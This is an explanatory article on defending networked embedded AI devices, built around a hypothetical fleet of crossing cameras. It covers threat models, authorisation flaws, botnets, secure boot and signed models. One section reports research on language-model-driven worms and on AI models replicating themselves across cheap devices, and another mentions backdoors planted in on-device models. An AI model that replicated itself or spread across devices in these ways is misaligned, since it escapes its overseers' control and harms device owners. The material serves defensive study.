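# Detecting and defending against hacking of networked embedded AI devices

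## The device, its parts and its attackers

An embedded AI device is a product with a built-in computer that runs a trained model close to where its data is collected. Examples include doorbell cameras, delivery robots, cars, washing machines and vibration sensors on factory pumps. Running a model on an input to get an output is called inference. Training usually happens on much larger computers, and the manufacturer then copies the finished model to the device. Most such devices stay connected to a cloud service for new models, fault reports or remote control, and some move things in the physical world. Securing one therefore means protecting a small computer, a model and often the machinery it controls.

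### A camera at a crossing

A hypothetical fleet of 10,000 cameras at a city's pedestrian crossings illustrates the scale of the problems. Each camera runs a 4 MB neural network ten times a second to detect people on the crossing, and it can delay the green light for cars so that a slow walker has time to cross. Each camera therefore runs 864,000 inferences a day, and the fleet runs 8.64 billion. If the network made an error on one frame in a million, the fleet would produce 8,640 errors a day even without an attack.

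The invention closely resembles systems under study. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) reports a simulation of 10,000 crossings in which a detection extends the signal when fewer than four seconds remain, at most twice per crossing. In *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), two cameras watch each crossing area and the controller adds up to 3, 6 or 8 seconds of green, depending on how much difficulty the pedestrian has. Both designs limit how far a detection can change the light, which is one of the better security features such a camera can have.

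The sensor turns light into a frame of numbers and sends it over a short internal connection to the processor. The processor runs the firmware (the software stored in a device that starts it and runs its hardware) and an inference runtime, a program that reads the model file and does the arithmetic it describes. Most of that arithmetic happens in an accelerator, circuitry built to multiply many small numbers at once. Working memory holds the frame and the intermediate results while the device has power, and flash memory keeps the firmware and the model file even when the power is off. If the output is "person on the crossing", the processor sends a request to the actuator, here the controller that switches the light. A network link carries status reports to a cloud service, and an update service, which may well run on the same servers, sends new firmware and models to the device.

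The model file consists mostly of weights, the stored numbers that determine what a trained model computes. Training normally produces them as 32-bit numbers. Quantisation stores them in fewer bits, often eight, so that the model fits a small device. In the common scheme, each stored integer q stands for the value s × (q − z), where the scale s and the zero point z apply to a whole group of weights. A network of four million weights takes about 4 MB at eight bits per weight, compared with 16 MB at 32 bits. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) points out that optimisation often removes the redundancy of large cloud models, so the physical integrity of memory matters more on a small device.

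### Checks, keys and leaks

A hash is a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long, that a public formula computes from a file of any length. Changing one weight in a model file gives a completely different hash, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. On its own, a hash detects accidental corruption better than deliberate tampering, because an attacker who replaces the model can also replace the hash stored next to it.

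A digital signature closes that gap. The manufacturer computes it from the file's hash with a private key that never leaves its premises, and every camera checks it with the matching public key. A message authentication code does a similar job with one secret key that both sides share. It is much faster, but any device that can check such a code can also forge one. If 10,000 cameras hold the same secret key, a thief who extracts it from one camera can forge messages to the other 9,999, whereas the public key can't be used to forge signatures.

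These checks need a starting point that an attacker cannot rewrite. This is the root of trust, a small part of the device, usually in hardware, that every other security check relies on. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical arrangement in which the manufacturer burns a public key into the chip, and the chip uses it to check the firmware before running it. This start-up sequence is called secure boot. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor and memory that the main operating system cannot read or alter, so keys kept there can stay safe even if an attacker takes over the rest of the device. A TEE separates programs from each other, but that does not by itself stop an attacker with physical access to the hardware. Arm's TrustZone, the TEE in many embedded chips, does not encrypt its memory (Huckelberry et al., 2024), so someone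 who taps the wiring may be able to read it.

Some attacks bypass the software. A side channel leaks information through timing, power use or radio emission rather than through the output. Huckelberry and colleagues cite an experiment in which Batina and others recovered the layers, neurons and weights of neural networks on two microcontrollers (small single-chip computers) from electromagnetic emissions. Fault injection causes hardware errors on purpose, for example by disturbing voltage or memory. A well-timed error can make a processor skip an instruction, such as the one that checks a signature, or flip a bit in a weight. With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 0, a stored weight of 50 represents 1.0. Flipping its top bit changes the stored number to −78, which represents −1.56.

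Security engineers sort these harms under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality fails when somebody copies the crossing network or the street footage. Integrity fails when somebody alters the network so that it misses everyone in a wheelchair. Availability fails when somebody floods the camera with network traffic and no output arrives before the light changes. One kind of failure can lead to another, since an attacker could use a stolen copy of the crossing network to practise fooling it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that converts the compiled models in phone apps back into a form researchers can analyse. Adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make a model give a wrong output) succeeded 89.03% of the time with that form, against 10.23% without it.

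### Neither a server nor an ordinary gadget

An AI camera on a street pole is harder to protect than a model in a locked data centre, which its operator can patch the same day. Anyone with a ladder can reach the camera. It has to keep working through network outages, when it can miss an urgent patch, and street equipment tends to stay in service for years. Sen and Dasgupta (2026) note in *Trustworthy Edge AI* that firmware in such devices may go unpatched for long periods and accumulate exploitable flaws. The camera's output also controls physical equipment, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns, in guidance that took effect on 15 July 2026, that autonomous systems may act faster than people can intervene.

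A connected thermostat shares most of these problems, but it has no model weights, a large file of numbers that determines a device's behaviour and that no engineer can interpret by reading. Because weights are data, an altered model runs on genuine code without crashing, and inspecting the program reveals nothing. The review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues describes DeepPayload, a technique that inserts a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) into a model inside a finished app, without retraining. It worked on 54 of 116 Android apps. Another team left the models unchanged, altered the code that prepares images for them, and succeeded with 81.56% of 320 apps. Attackers can open and rebuild phone app packages at leisure, so these rates are weak evidence about a camera with secure boot. However, secure boot helps here only if its signature also covers the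 model file, and a buyer should ask whether it does.

Memory limits which of the usual defences a device can run. Huckelberry and colleagues surveyed TinyML, machine learning on microcontrollers, where the example boards have between 340 KB and 1 MB of working memory and 1 or 2 MB of storage. They cite a model that listens for spoken keywords and uses 216 KB of memory and 687 KB of flash. On a chip with 320 KB of memory and 1 MB of flash, that leaves 102 KB and 312 KB for everything else. Mbed TLS, a compact version of the protocol that protects web traffic, needs 45 to 300 KB, plus a 16 KB buffer and separate networking software. Masking, which mixes random values into a computation so that power use reveals less, can in the worst case require over seven times the processor cycles and eleven times the memory. Huckelberry and colleagues judge both likely too demanding for these devices, along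 with memory encryption, redundant computation and defences that clean each input with a second neural network.

Small devices can still use several worthwhile defenses. Common microcontrollers come with secure boot and locks against reading and writing memory, though the cheapest chips protect only a few kilobytes. AES encryption takes under 1 KB of code, and software for signed updates takes about 55 KB of storage, including its network code. Adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial inputs so that it learns to withstand them, uses none of the device's resources because it happens before delivery.

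The survey infers much of this verdict from code sizes, as it acknowledges, and calls for proper measurements. It also covers smaller devices than the crossing camera, whose 4 MB model would not fit in the storage of any of the survey's three microcontroller boards. The city's cameras need a larger chip or extra flash, and a vendor who claims that TLS does not fit on them should have to support the claim with figures.

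### Five attackers

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, from where, and for what. Shostack + Friends' *Threat Model Thursday* applies four questions to Arm's published threat model for a network camera: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the job was done well. Listing the assets that need protection helps answer the second question. Trusted Firmware's *generic threat model*, for microcontroller security software, includes the root keys, the protected code and the logs, and for a network camera it adds the certificate for connecting to the cloud. The list for an AI camera also needs the model file, the settings that govern the model's use, and the path from the sensor to the processor.

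The table ranks five potential attackers of the crossing fleet. The order is a judgement based more on how many cameras an attacker can affect, and how easily, than on how much skill the attack takes.

| Rank | Attacker | Access at the start | Likely goal | Parts within reach at once | Parts within reach after one more failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote attacker | An internet connection | Control of many cameras, footage | Network link, cloud service, update service | Firmware, runtime, model file, actuator |
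| 2 | Supplier | The product before delivery | A hidden way in, or a backdoor in the model | Processor, accelerator, firmware, runtime, model file | Actuator, cloud service |
| 3 | Person holding the device | The board, its ports and the lens | A copy of the model and the keys | Sensor, memory, processor | Firmware, model file, cloud service |
| 4 | Dishonest member of the fleet | One genuine camera's credentials | Corruption of whatever the cameras share | The cloud service's intake of data | Model files on other cameras |
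| 5 | Co-resident program | A place on the same processor | The model, or the processor's time | Processor, accelerator, shared memory | Runtime, model file, actuator |

The remote attacker comes first because they can attack from any distance and one flaw may give them access to 10,000 cameras. Arm's *Five Steps to Successful Threat Modelling* puts most attacks in this category. The TinyML survey by Huckelberry and colleagues also supports this ranking. On a standard severity scale from 0 to 10, it gives 7.5 to interception of traffic and to malicious model updates, and 4.2 to side channels. However, those scores rate a flaw in a single device and don't account for fleet size or what depends on the actuator.

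Suppliers have deeper access than anyone else because the chip maker, the firmware contractor and the publisher of a free pre-trained network all work on the product before the city owns it. They rank second rather than first because there are few of them and they have contracts and reputations to lose. Arm classes disgruntled people in the supply chain as malicious insiders, a category it describes as often overlooked.

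An attacker with physical possession of a camera can do almost anything to it, but only to that camera, unless the fleet shares a key. Someone who can only get in front of the camera can do less, but needs no tools. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists placing patterns in a camera's view as a way to mislead a vision system without any digital break-in.

The dishonest member is a genuine camera, with valid credentials, under an attacker's control. It matters most in federated learning, where devices send model updates instead of raw data to a server that combines them. Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, cite work in which a single compromised participant poisoned the shared model in one round of training. Attacks with other goals took more participants or more rounds, and models slowly recovered once the attack stopped. Ranking this attacker fourth seems right while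 the crossing cameras only run a trained network, but it would rank higher if they started to learn together.

A malicious program running alongside the device's own software ranks last because simple devices often can't host one. *PermuteV* (2025) argues that devices running a single program, or a very basic operating system, give malicious software little chance to spy on other programs, and that physical access is the bigger worry. A camera with a full operating system and downloadable apps would need a different ranking.

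Readers of a security claim about such a device should check what attacker it assumes, because researchers choose very different ones. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) assumes an attacker who controls the main operating system and wants to steal the model, but it also assumes that the device starts up securely and that the model is delivered to it securely. The attacker in *Breaking TinyML* (2026) has temporary physical access to the device and can feed in signals that bypass the sensor. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) excludes side channels, fault injection, invasive changes to hardware and denial of service. Such exclusions are normal in research, but a product built on this kind of design could meet every security claim in the paper and still be compromised by someone with physical access to it.

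### One camera, four questions

Guidance from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security turns this kind of analysis into a routine for organisations that run AI devices, with three pillars. The first covers attackers who use AI, and includes monitoring devices for abnormal behaviour. The second protects the AI system through an inventory of every device, a bill of materials that includes models, a separate identity for each machine with short-lived credentials where possible, signatures on models and settings, and destruction of keys when a device is taken out of service. The third covers people and business processes, and includes limits on where personal data go, fail-safes that do not depend on the AI, and working human overrides.

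The inventory sorts systems into safety-critical, business-critical and operational tiers. The guidance does not define the boundaries, so the operator has to justify its choice of tier, which depends on the junction as well as the camera. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* uses a Colorado Department of Transportation formula for fixed signals that divides the crossing distance by walking speed and adds a buffer of at least two seconds. At a crossing 12 metres wide, a walking speed of 1.2 metres a second and a two-second buffer give pedestrians 12 seconds. Someone who walks at 0.8 metres a second needs 15, and is still in the road when the time runs out. If the city relies on the camera to cover those three seconds, the camera is safety-critical. If the city timed the light for slow walkers instead, at 17 seconds, a lower tier would be defensible.

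The "1 device" exercise comes next and has four questions about a single real device. The first is what the device decides on its own. Ten times a second, the camera determines whether a person is on the crossing and, from that, whether to request more time, and nobody approves the request.

The second question is which inputs influence those decisions. They include the image, dirt on the lens, the current phase of the light and the camera's settings. For example, if the camera requests more time whenever the network's confidence exceeds 0.5, an intruder who changes that threshold to 0.99 makes it ignore many pedestrians without altering the model or the code. The guidance gives a similar example, in which somebody changes a safety alarm's trigger from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch.

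The effect of a fault or an attack depends on what the camera then reports. If it stops reporting, the crossing returns to fixed timing. If it misses people, the timing is also fixed, but this is worse because no fault light comes on. If it reports people who are not there, it holds up traffic, and without a limit on the added time the cars might never get a green light. With a limit of eight seconds, constant false reports lengthen a 90-second signal cycle by about nine per cent.

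The last question is what fallback exists when the AI stops working or can no longer be trusted. For the crossing, a reasonable fallback is fixed timing long enough for slow walkers, a push button, and a way for staff to disconnect any camera from the light. The limit has to be set in the traffic controller, since an intruder who controls the camera can change any limit inside it. This follows the guidance's principle that a safe fallback must not rely on the AI. On a tight budget, the fallback may be the best place to start, because it helps against all five attackers and others nobody has thought of.

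### Where the research has gone

Tsiatsikas and colleagues checked whether published defences match published attacks. They searched the Scopus database for peer-reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 on attacks and defences for on-device inference and found 260 distinct records. They dropped 170 after reading titles and abstracts and 29 after reading the full text, which left 17 attack papers and 44 defence papers. They report a total of 71 works, probably because they also count the ten earlier surveys they discuss separately.

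| Type | Attack papers (of 17) | Defence papers (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | 6 (35%) | 0 |
| Theft of the model and other intellectual property | 4 (24%) | 27 (61%) |
| Physical | 2 (12%) | 3 (7%) |
| Data privacy | 2 (12%) | 10 (23%) |
| Integrity | 2 (12%) | 3 (7%) |
| Availability | 1 (6%) | 0 |

The defence counts add up to 43, one short of the total, and the review gives the share for intellectual property as half in its abstract and two thirds in its conclusion. Neither discrepancy changes the main finding that researchers have worked hardest on keeping the model secret, which is mainly the manufacturer's concern. The city cares more about wrong or missing outputs, which few or no defence papers address.

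The two zeros need careful interpretation. The zero for adversarial inputs is partly a result of the search terms. A search for "on-device inference" or "TinyML" would miss a paper on making image recognition robust in general, even if its method works on a camera. Defences against adversarial inputs on small devices also exist. Huckelberry and colleagues describe Costa and Pinto's tests of six of them on quantised networks, in which two forms of adversarial training performed best. The shortage of work on microcontrollers seems more likely to be real, since only two of the 44 defence papers are devoted to TinyML, both from 2025 and both about integrity.

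## How devices are taken over through networks, cloud services and apps

Most known takeovers of connected devices start with an ordinary weakness: a password shared by many devices, a management page open to the internet, a cloud service that doesn't check who owns a device, or outdated software. None of the attackers described here had to alter a model or give one deceptive inputs. Known incidents are a biased sample, because people are more likely to notice a crude break-in to thousands of devices than the careful theft of one model. Still, an attacker who can log in has no reason to try anything harder, so it makes sense to close these routes first.

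### A valid login for somebody else's device

The DJI Romo is a robot vacuum with a camera, microphones and mapping sensors. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his with a PlayStation 5 controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the security token that proved he owned it. The servers accepted the same token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, and he could watch their live camera feeds.

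Azdoufal took his findings to The Verge, which contacted DJI, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. The news broke in February 2026. Because the flaw was in DJI's servers, DJI could fix it without waiting for thousands of owners to install an update. DroneDJ (2026) reports that DJI says it has fixed the flaw and that nobody appears to have misused customers' data. Outsiders can't easily check the second claim, since the evidence would be in DJI's own server logs.

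DJI's servers checked who was making a request (authentication) but not whether that party was allowed to do what it asked (authorisation). The two are easy to confuse because a system with one user and one device works without an authorisation check.

Suppose camera 17 in the crossing fleet connects to the city's cloud service. The server authenticates the camera by sending it a fresh random number, which the camera signs with its private key, and checking the signature against the public key on file. If camera 17 then requests the settings of camera 18, the server has to check whether camera 17 may read them, and refuse. With 10,000 cameras, there are 100 million possible pairs of caller and target. A server that checks only the login allows all of them, although only the 10,000 pairs in which a camera requests its own settings are legitimate.

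The server has to do the lookup at every request. An app that shows customers only their own devices gives no protection, because anyone can write a different app, as Azdoufal did. Staff accounts need limits too. For example, a technician might be allowed to restart the 200 cameras in one district but not to change the confidence threshold that determines when a camera requests more time. A tester can check for this fault in an afternoon with two cameras, by logging in as one and requesting the other's footage, settings and restart function. The server should refuse every request.

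Like DJI, the Chinese company Unitree left out this check. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* reports that the cloud service for Unitree's G1 humanoid robot would decrypt a robot's key material for any logged-in user, even one with a free account, without checking that the user owned the robot.

### One secret for many devices

An earlier flaw in Unitree robots could be exploited over Bluetooth, without a cloud service. On 20 September 2025, researchers disclosed a weakness in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to enter a robot's Wi-Fi settings. An attacker within radio range could gain root access, which means complete control of the operating system. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre discovered the flaw, which affects the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1.

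The vulnerability database of NIST, the US standards institute, records the weakness as a hard-coded cryptographic key, meaning one written into the software. Such a key is normally the same in every copy, so the robots had the same weakness as cameras that share one secret key. The researchers also warned that an infected robot could find others within Bluetooth range and take them over without human help. This was a prediction based on the flaw, not a report of an outbreak. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* adds that actual spread would depend on how owners configure and patch their robots, and Bluetooth's short range would limit it to places where several robots work close together.

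The repair was slower than DJI's because it had to be installed on the robots themselves. Unitree acknowledged the problem on 29 September and said that most fixes were complete and updates would follow, according to a Particle News summary, which is weak evidence for this. The researchers advised owners to switch Bluetooth off.

Shared passwords do the same damage as shared keys, and they sometimes exist because customers want them. *Copeland refrigeration controllers hit by critical flaws threatening supermarkets and cold storage* (Jacobs) describes an administrator account whose password was derived from the date each day, so anyone who knew the pattern could work it out. Researchers at the security company Armis found this flaw and nine others after accidentally crashing a controller at a large retailer. Copeland's vice president of software, Josh Weaver, said customers had asked for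 repeatable passwords, which made maintenance easier for contractors. He also estimated that two thirds of North American grocery stores use Copeland products, though not all use the affected ones. Copeland has since removed the predictable passwords and issued new firmware.

A city with 10,000 cameras on poles will get the same request from its own maintenance firm. Technicians do need quick access, because they can't wait on a ladder while head office looks up a password. A personal login that works for one district and expires at the end of the shift would meet that need.

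### Controllers on the open internet

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers began changing the settings of refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets. These are conventional controllers, not AI devices, but the attack is relevant because, like a crossing camera, they are connected, stay in service for years, are maintained by outside contractors and control something physical.

The attackers triggered long defrost cycles in about 700 stores, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. Monitoring teams noticed odd temperatures in the morning, and one store manager in Normandy found his freezers at 40 °C. He had the equipment running again the same day but threw away €3,000 worth of food. Two stores in Alsace lost €270,000, according to a French broadcaster cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit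 by Cyber-Attack*.

Early accounts blamed a software flaw. A source close to the French prime minister told AFP that the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, had identified a vulnerability in a Danish supplier's software (Khaleej Times, *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack*, 2026). The supplier, Danfoss, replied that most of the affected equipment was too old to receive updates. Nine days later, ANSSI's director general, Vincent Strubel, told the Senate that the attackers had relied on elementary security failings and weak passwords (David, *« Des défauts de sécurisation élémentaire et des mots de passe faibles »*, 2026). Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire* quotes Strubel as ruling out the flaws that researchers had already published in Danfoss controllers and naming direct exposure to the internet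 as the leading fault.

Strubel's account deserves more weight than the early ones because ANSSI had investigated by then. Old software is still a risk. Tom's Guide's *Cyberattaque des frigos de supermarchés* reports that the attackers also reached some newer Danfoss controllers whose owners had not installed available updates. However, even a fully updated controller would have been an easy target if it was open to the internet with a weak password.

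The exposure was publicly known. A scan on 19 August 2026, cited by Infosecurity Magazine, found 3,726 controllers of one Danfoss model reachable from the public internet. ANSSI had advised against connecting industrial equipment this way since 2014, but Laurence notes in *Cyberattaque des frigos* that the agency cannot make supermarkets follow the advice. Tom's Guide also reports 2022 attacks on refrigeration controllers in 16 Russian supermarkets and 40 Israeli stores.

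Owners had to secure the controller as well as turn the temperature back down. The French government's incident response centre warned that a factory reset is not enough. A reset alone can restore the default password that let the attacker in. Gândul's *Incident de securitate ce vizează vulnerabilități ale unor instalații frigorifice* lists the measures the authorities recommended: blocking access from the internet, resetting and reconfiguring the controller, updating its firmware, changing the default passwords, and letting contractors in only through a VPN, an encrypted connection that requires its own login.

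Security researchers at Claroty had shown in August that a compromised Danfoss controller could switch off cooling while reporting false temperatures. Strubel did not attribute the October attack to that work, but it matters to anyone monitoring devices remotely. A hijacked crossing camera could likewise report normal operation, so the city needs at least one independent sign of trouble, such as the traffic controller's own log of how often it extends the green light.

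On 9 November France blamed Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps for the attack. By then similar attacks had hit supermarkets in at least 12 European countries, according to The Straits Times' *After fridge hacks, home appliances could be next, warns EU cyber chief*. If France is right, an attacker with the resources of a state had only to exploit weak passwords to attack the food supply of a large country.

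### Two million television boxes

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control. The security company XLab received its first sample of the Kimwolf botnet's software on 24 October 2025, according to CyberInsider. An internet address that the infected devices contacted for orders soon overtook Google at the top of a ranking of the most requested names by Cloudflare, a large network company. XLab estimated that the botnet had 1.8 million devices in more than 220 countries. By January 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) put the number at more than two million, a vast number of them unofficial Android TV boxes, which were cheap streaming devices and not AI devices. The operators used the botnet to flood websites with traffic (a distributed denial-of-service attack) and to relay other people's abusive traffic.

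Many of the boxes came with insecure software from the factory, according to Quinn in *Two Million Android Devices Hijacked by Kimwolf Botnet*. A home router normally blocks connections from outside, but the operators got around this through residential proxy services, which sell customers the use of other people's home internet connections. Krebs on Security explains that the software behind these services often comes quietly bundled with phone apps and games. CyberScoop reports that Kimwolf spread rapidly once its operators learned to abuse these services to reach and control vulnerable boxes from inside the home.

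Devices need passwords even when only trusted equipment is supposed to be able to reach them, which is a common excuse for leaving passwords out. The cabinet serving a camera at a crossing may also contain an advertising screen or a cheap router from another contractor, and the camera shouldn't accept commands from either. Putting the camera on a separate section of the network helps, but its services must still require credentials.

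On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Kimwolf and three other botnets, Aisuru, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes the seizure of internet domains and virtual servers, while the Canadian and German operations targeted the botnets' operators. Together, the four botnets had hijacked more than three million devices. Prosecutors allege that Kimwolf issued more than 25,000 attack commands and that some of the botnets' attacks reached about 30 terabits per second.

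Thirty terabits per second shared among three million devices is only 10 megabits per second each, about what one good video stream needs. At that rate, the 10,000 crossing cameras could send 100 gigabits per second to somebody else's website, while each camera's traffic would look almost normal on its own. Kimwolf's operators wanted the internet connection and had no interest in the television, so a city's cameras could be attacked for their connections alone.

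Seizing the command servers cuts the operators off from the boxes but doesn't repair them. Their software is as vulnerable as before, and other criminals can attack it. If no manufacturer supports an unofficial device, the owner's only dependable remedy is probably to unplug it.

### Worms that adapt to each target

A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next. Older worms carried a fixed set of break-in methods, so patching the flaws those methods exploited stopped them. Two studies from 2026 examined whether a worm could use a language model to choose a method for each machine it reaches.

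Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto built a working prototype worm for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* and released it only into an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices. The worm used an open-weight language model that anyone can download and that is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Whenever it took over a machine with a suitable processor, it ran a copy of the model there. Smaller infected devices sent their queries to that machine, so a camera that couldn't run a language model could still take part in the attack.

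The researchers ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, without human intervention. On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The preprint also states that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure appears to come from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm identified.

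These rates come from a network in which the researchers had deliberately given every machine common, known weaknesses. A well-kept network would have fewer. But the researchers also left out features that would have helped the worm hide. They withheld parts of the method to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot yet repeat the work, and the paper was still under peer review when it was released in June. David Lie, a Toronto professor who did not work on the study, called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns*, and pointed out that AI can also help find and fix such weaknesses.

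The most worrying result for device makers may be that the worm used published security advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public only after the model's training had ended. Advisories help owners patch their devices, but a worm like this could use them to attack within days of publication. A camera updated twice a year would be exposed for most of the time between updates.

Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, from October 2026, is about worms that would run only on cheap devices. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes how Anthropic's researchers connected 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, at about $55 each, and ran a 25-billion-parameter model across them. A smaller model set itself up on eight of nine types of hardware. In *Hackers’ new weapon could soon hide in your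 smart home* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Nicolas Papernot, one of the Toronto researchers, said that splitting a model across several weak devices was the new part.

The study did not produce a worm that spreads through real homes. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* (Gupta, 2026) reports that models under 30 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on cheap devices, could complete the separate steps of replication but struggled to get through the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests from which the researchers had removed some security steps. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* adds that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that succeeded. Anthropic expects the gap to close by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate.

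That date is an extrapolation, and the estimate of how far such a worm might spread is even weaker. The researchers called the estimate rough because they based it on one type of gadget and one past botnet, Kimwolf. Varun Chandrasekaran, who teaches computer engineering at the University of Illinois, found the work unsurprising and in line with similar findings. He cautioned in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) that nobody had independently verified it, and that people who use AI to improve their own attacks are currently the bigger threat.

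His ranking of the threats seems right for this year's security budgets, but it changes little about how to spend them, since a human attacker and a worm would both try weak passwords and unpatched services first. A worm that carries its own model also has to move files of several gigabytes, and Anthropic's researchers expect defenders to notice the traffic. A crossing camera normally receives a 4 MB model, so a 4 GB download would be a thousand times larger than anything it should get. Infected devices that use a model hosted elsewhere would be harder to spot.

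### Closing the routes

Five measures would have prevented or limited most of the incidents above. They are listed from most to least cost-effective, based on judgement rather than measurement.

Each device should have its own key. The chip generates a private key in the factory and never releases it, and the maker records the matching public key. A common type of public key takes 32 bytes, so the register for all 10,000 cameras is 320 KB. The main drawback is an extra step on the production line, but the city can then cancel a stolen camera's identity without affecting the others. Any remaining passwords should be random and different on every device, which rules out both Copeland's date-based password and a default printed in the manual.

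Authorisation on the server comes next because it depends on those separate identities. A server can't tell camera 17 from camera 18 if both present the same key. Authorisation takes some careful programming and a test that runs after every change to the service. One correction on the server protects every device already on the street, so it provides more protection for the effort than almost anything that requires new firmware.

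The third measure is to leave no management port open. A port is a numbered entrance at which a program waits for connections, and a camera rarely needs one that strangers can reach. The camera can instead connect out to the cloud service and receive instructions over that connection. Contractors who need direct access can use a VPN with personal logins. The city can check the result by scanning a camera from the internet and, because of Kimwolf, again from inside the roadside cabinet.

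A contact for reporting vulnerabilities requires a web page, a mailbox and someone to read the messages. The maker should promise to reply within a few days and not to sue people who report flaws in good faith. DJI heard about Azdoufal's discovery quickly even though he took it to a news site, but the next person to find a flaw may sell it instead. The contact ranks fourth because it does nothing until someone friendly finds a problem, but it is so easy to set up that no maker has a good reason to go without one. Having a contact does not satisfy legal duties to report flaws.

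The maker should also state how long it will provide security updates, with an end date for each model. This is the most expensive of the five promises because the maker has to pay engineers to maintain old products, and owners still have to install the updates. If the maker supports a camera for five years and the city uses it for fifteen, the camera goes ten years without security fixes. Signing protects updates during delivery, so it doesn't help once the maker stops writing them. The city should find out the end date before it signs the contract, while it can still negotiate a longer period or budget for replacements.

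## Letting only authentic firmware and models run

An intruder who gets into a device usually wants to keep access, and can do so by replacing the firmware or the model. Secure boot and signed updates are meant to stop the replacement from running.

### From the chip to the model file

Secure boot is a chain in which each program checks the next one before starting it. Raspberry Pi's RP2350, a microcontroller released in 2024, is a good example because the company has published how its chain works and has paid people to break it.

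The chain starts with the boot ROM, a short program that the factory builds into the chip's wiring. The boot ROM relies on 8 kB of one-time programmable memory, in which a bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back (Raspberry Pi, *Understanding RP2350's security features*, 2025). A camera maker would store the hash of its public key there, along with the setting that turns on secure boot. At power-on, the boot ROM copies the firmware from flash into memory inside the chip. The public key and the signature are attached to the firmware, according to slides by the security company IOActive (2025).

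The last two rows of the table apply to a larger device, such as the crossing camera, whose maker has to build those links itself.

| What the device checks | Compared with | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | The hash in one-time memory | The key belongs to the maker |
| Firmware | The signature, using that key | Nobody has changed the firmware since the maker signed it |
| Version number | The lowest version the device still allows | The firmware is not an old release with known flaws |
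| Operating system and inference runtime | A signature, checked by the firmware | Nobody has changed them since signing |
| Model file, labels and thresholds | A signature, checked by the inference runtime | The network and its settings are the ones the maker released together |

The boot ROM copies the firmware before checking it because an attacker can swap flash chips. Raspberry Pi's white paper describes someone who connects the original chip for the signature check and switches to another one when the processor fetches code to run. A copy inside the processor is safe from that swap. The model needs the same care, because a device that is short of memory may read weights straight from flash at every inference, long after the check. The crossing camera should load all 4 MB into working memory and check that copy. (An attacker may still be able to induce errors in the weights once they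 are there, which needs other defences.)

Makers can easily leave out the last link, since the camera works without it. A product also may not use every security feature its chip offers. All of the RP2350's security features are optional, and the circuits that detect tampering with its power supply are off by default. The city can ask the maker to change one byte in the firmware, then one in the model, then one in the settings, and show whether the camera rejects each change.

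### Settings need signatures too

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises operators to treat models, policies and configuration files as critical software, and to verify their signatures before loading them. Settings are often the easiest part for an intruder to change. On the crossing camera, these include the confidence threshold and the label file. If the network's output 1 means "person" and output 2 means "vehicle", swapping those two lines in the label file makes the camera report people as vehicles, even though the network itself is unchanged.

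If the maker signs each file separately, an attacker could combine this year's neural network with settings from two years ago, and every signature would be valid even though nobody had tested the combination. The maker can prevent this by signing a single list of all the files' hashes.

Some settings have to differ between cameras, such as the part of the image that contains the crossing. The maker can't reasonably measure 10,000 junctions, and the city shouldn't hold the maker's key. One solution is for the city to sign the local settings with its own key, while the maker's firmware enforces limits on them, for example by accepting only thresholds between 0.3 and 0.6. Someone who steals the city's key could then worsen detection but not disable it entirely. The limits also have to cover the image area, because the thief could otherwise restrict detection to a part of the image that shows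 only sky.

### Getting an update onto the device

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called SUIT on software updates for small connected devices. The group's central document, *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026), defines a manifest, a small signed file that describes an update, the devices it is for and where to find it.

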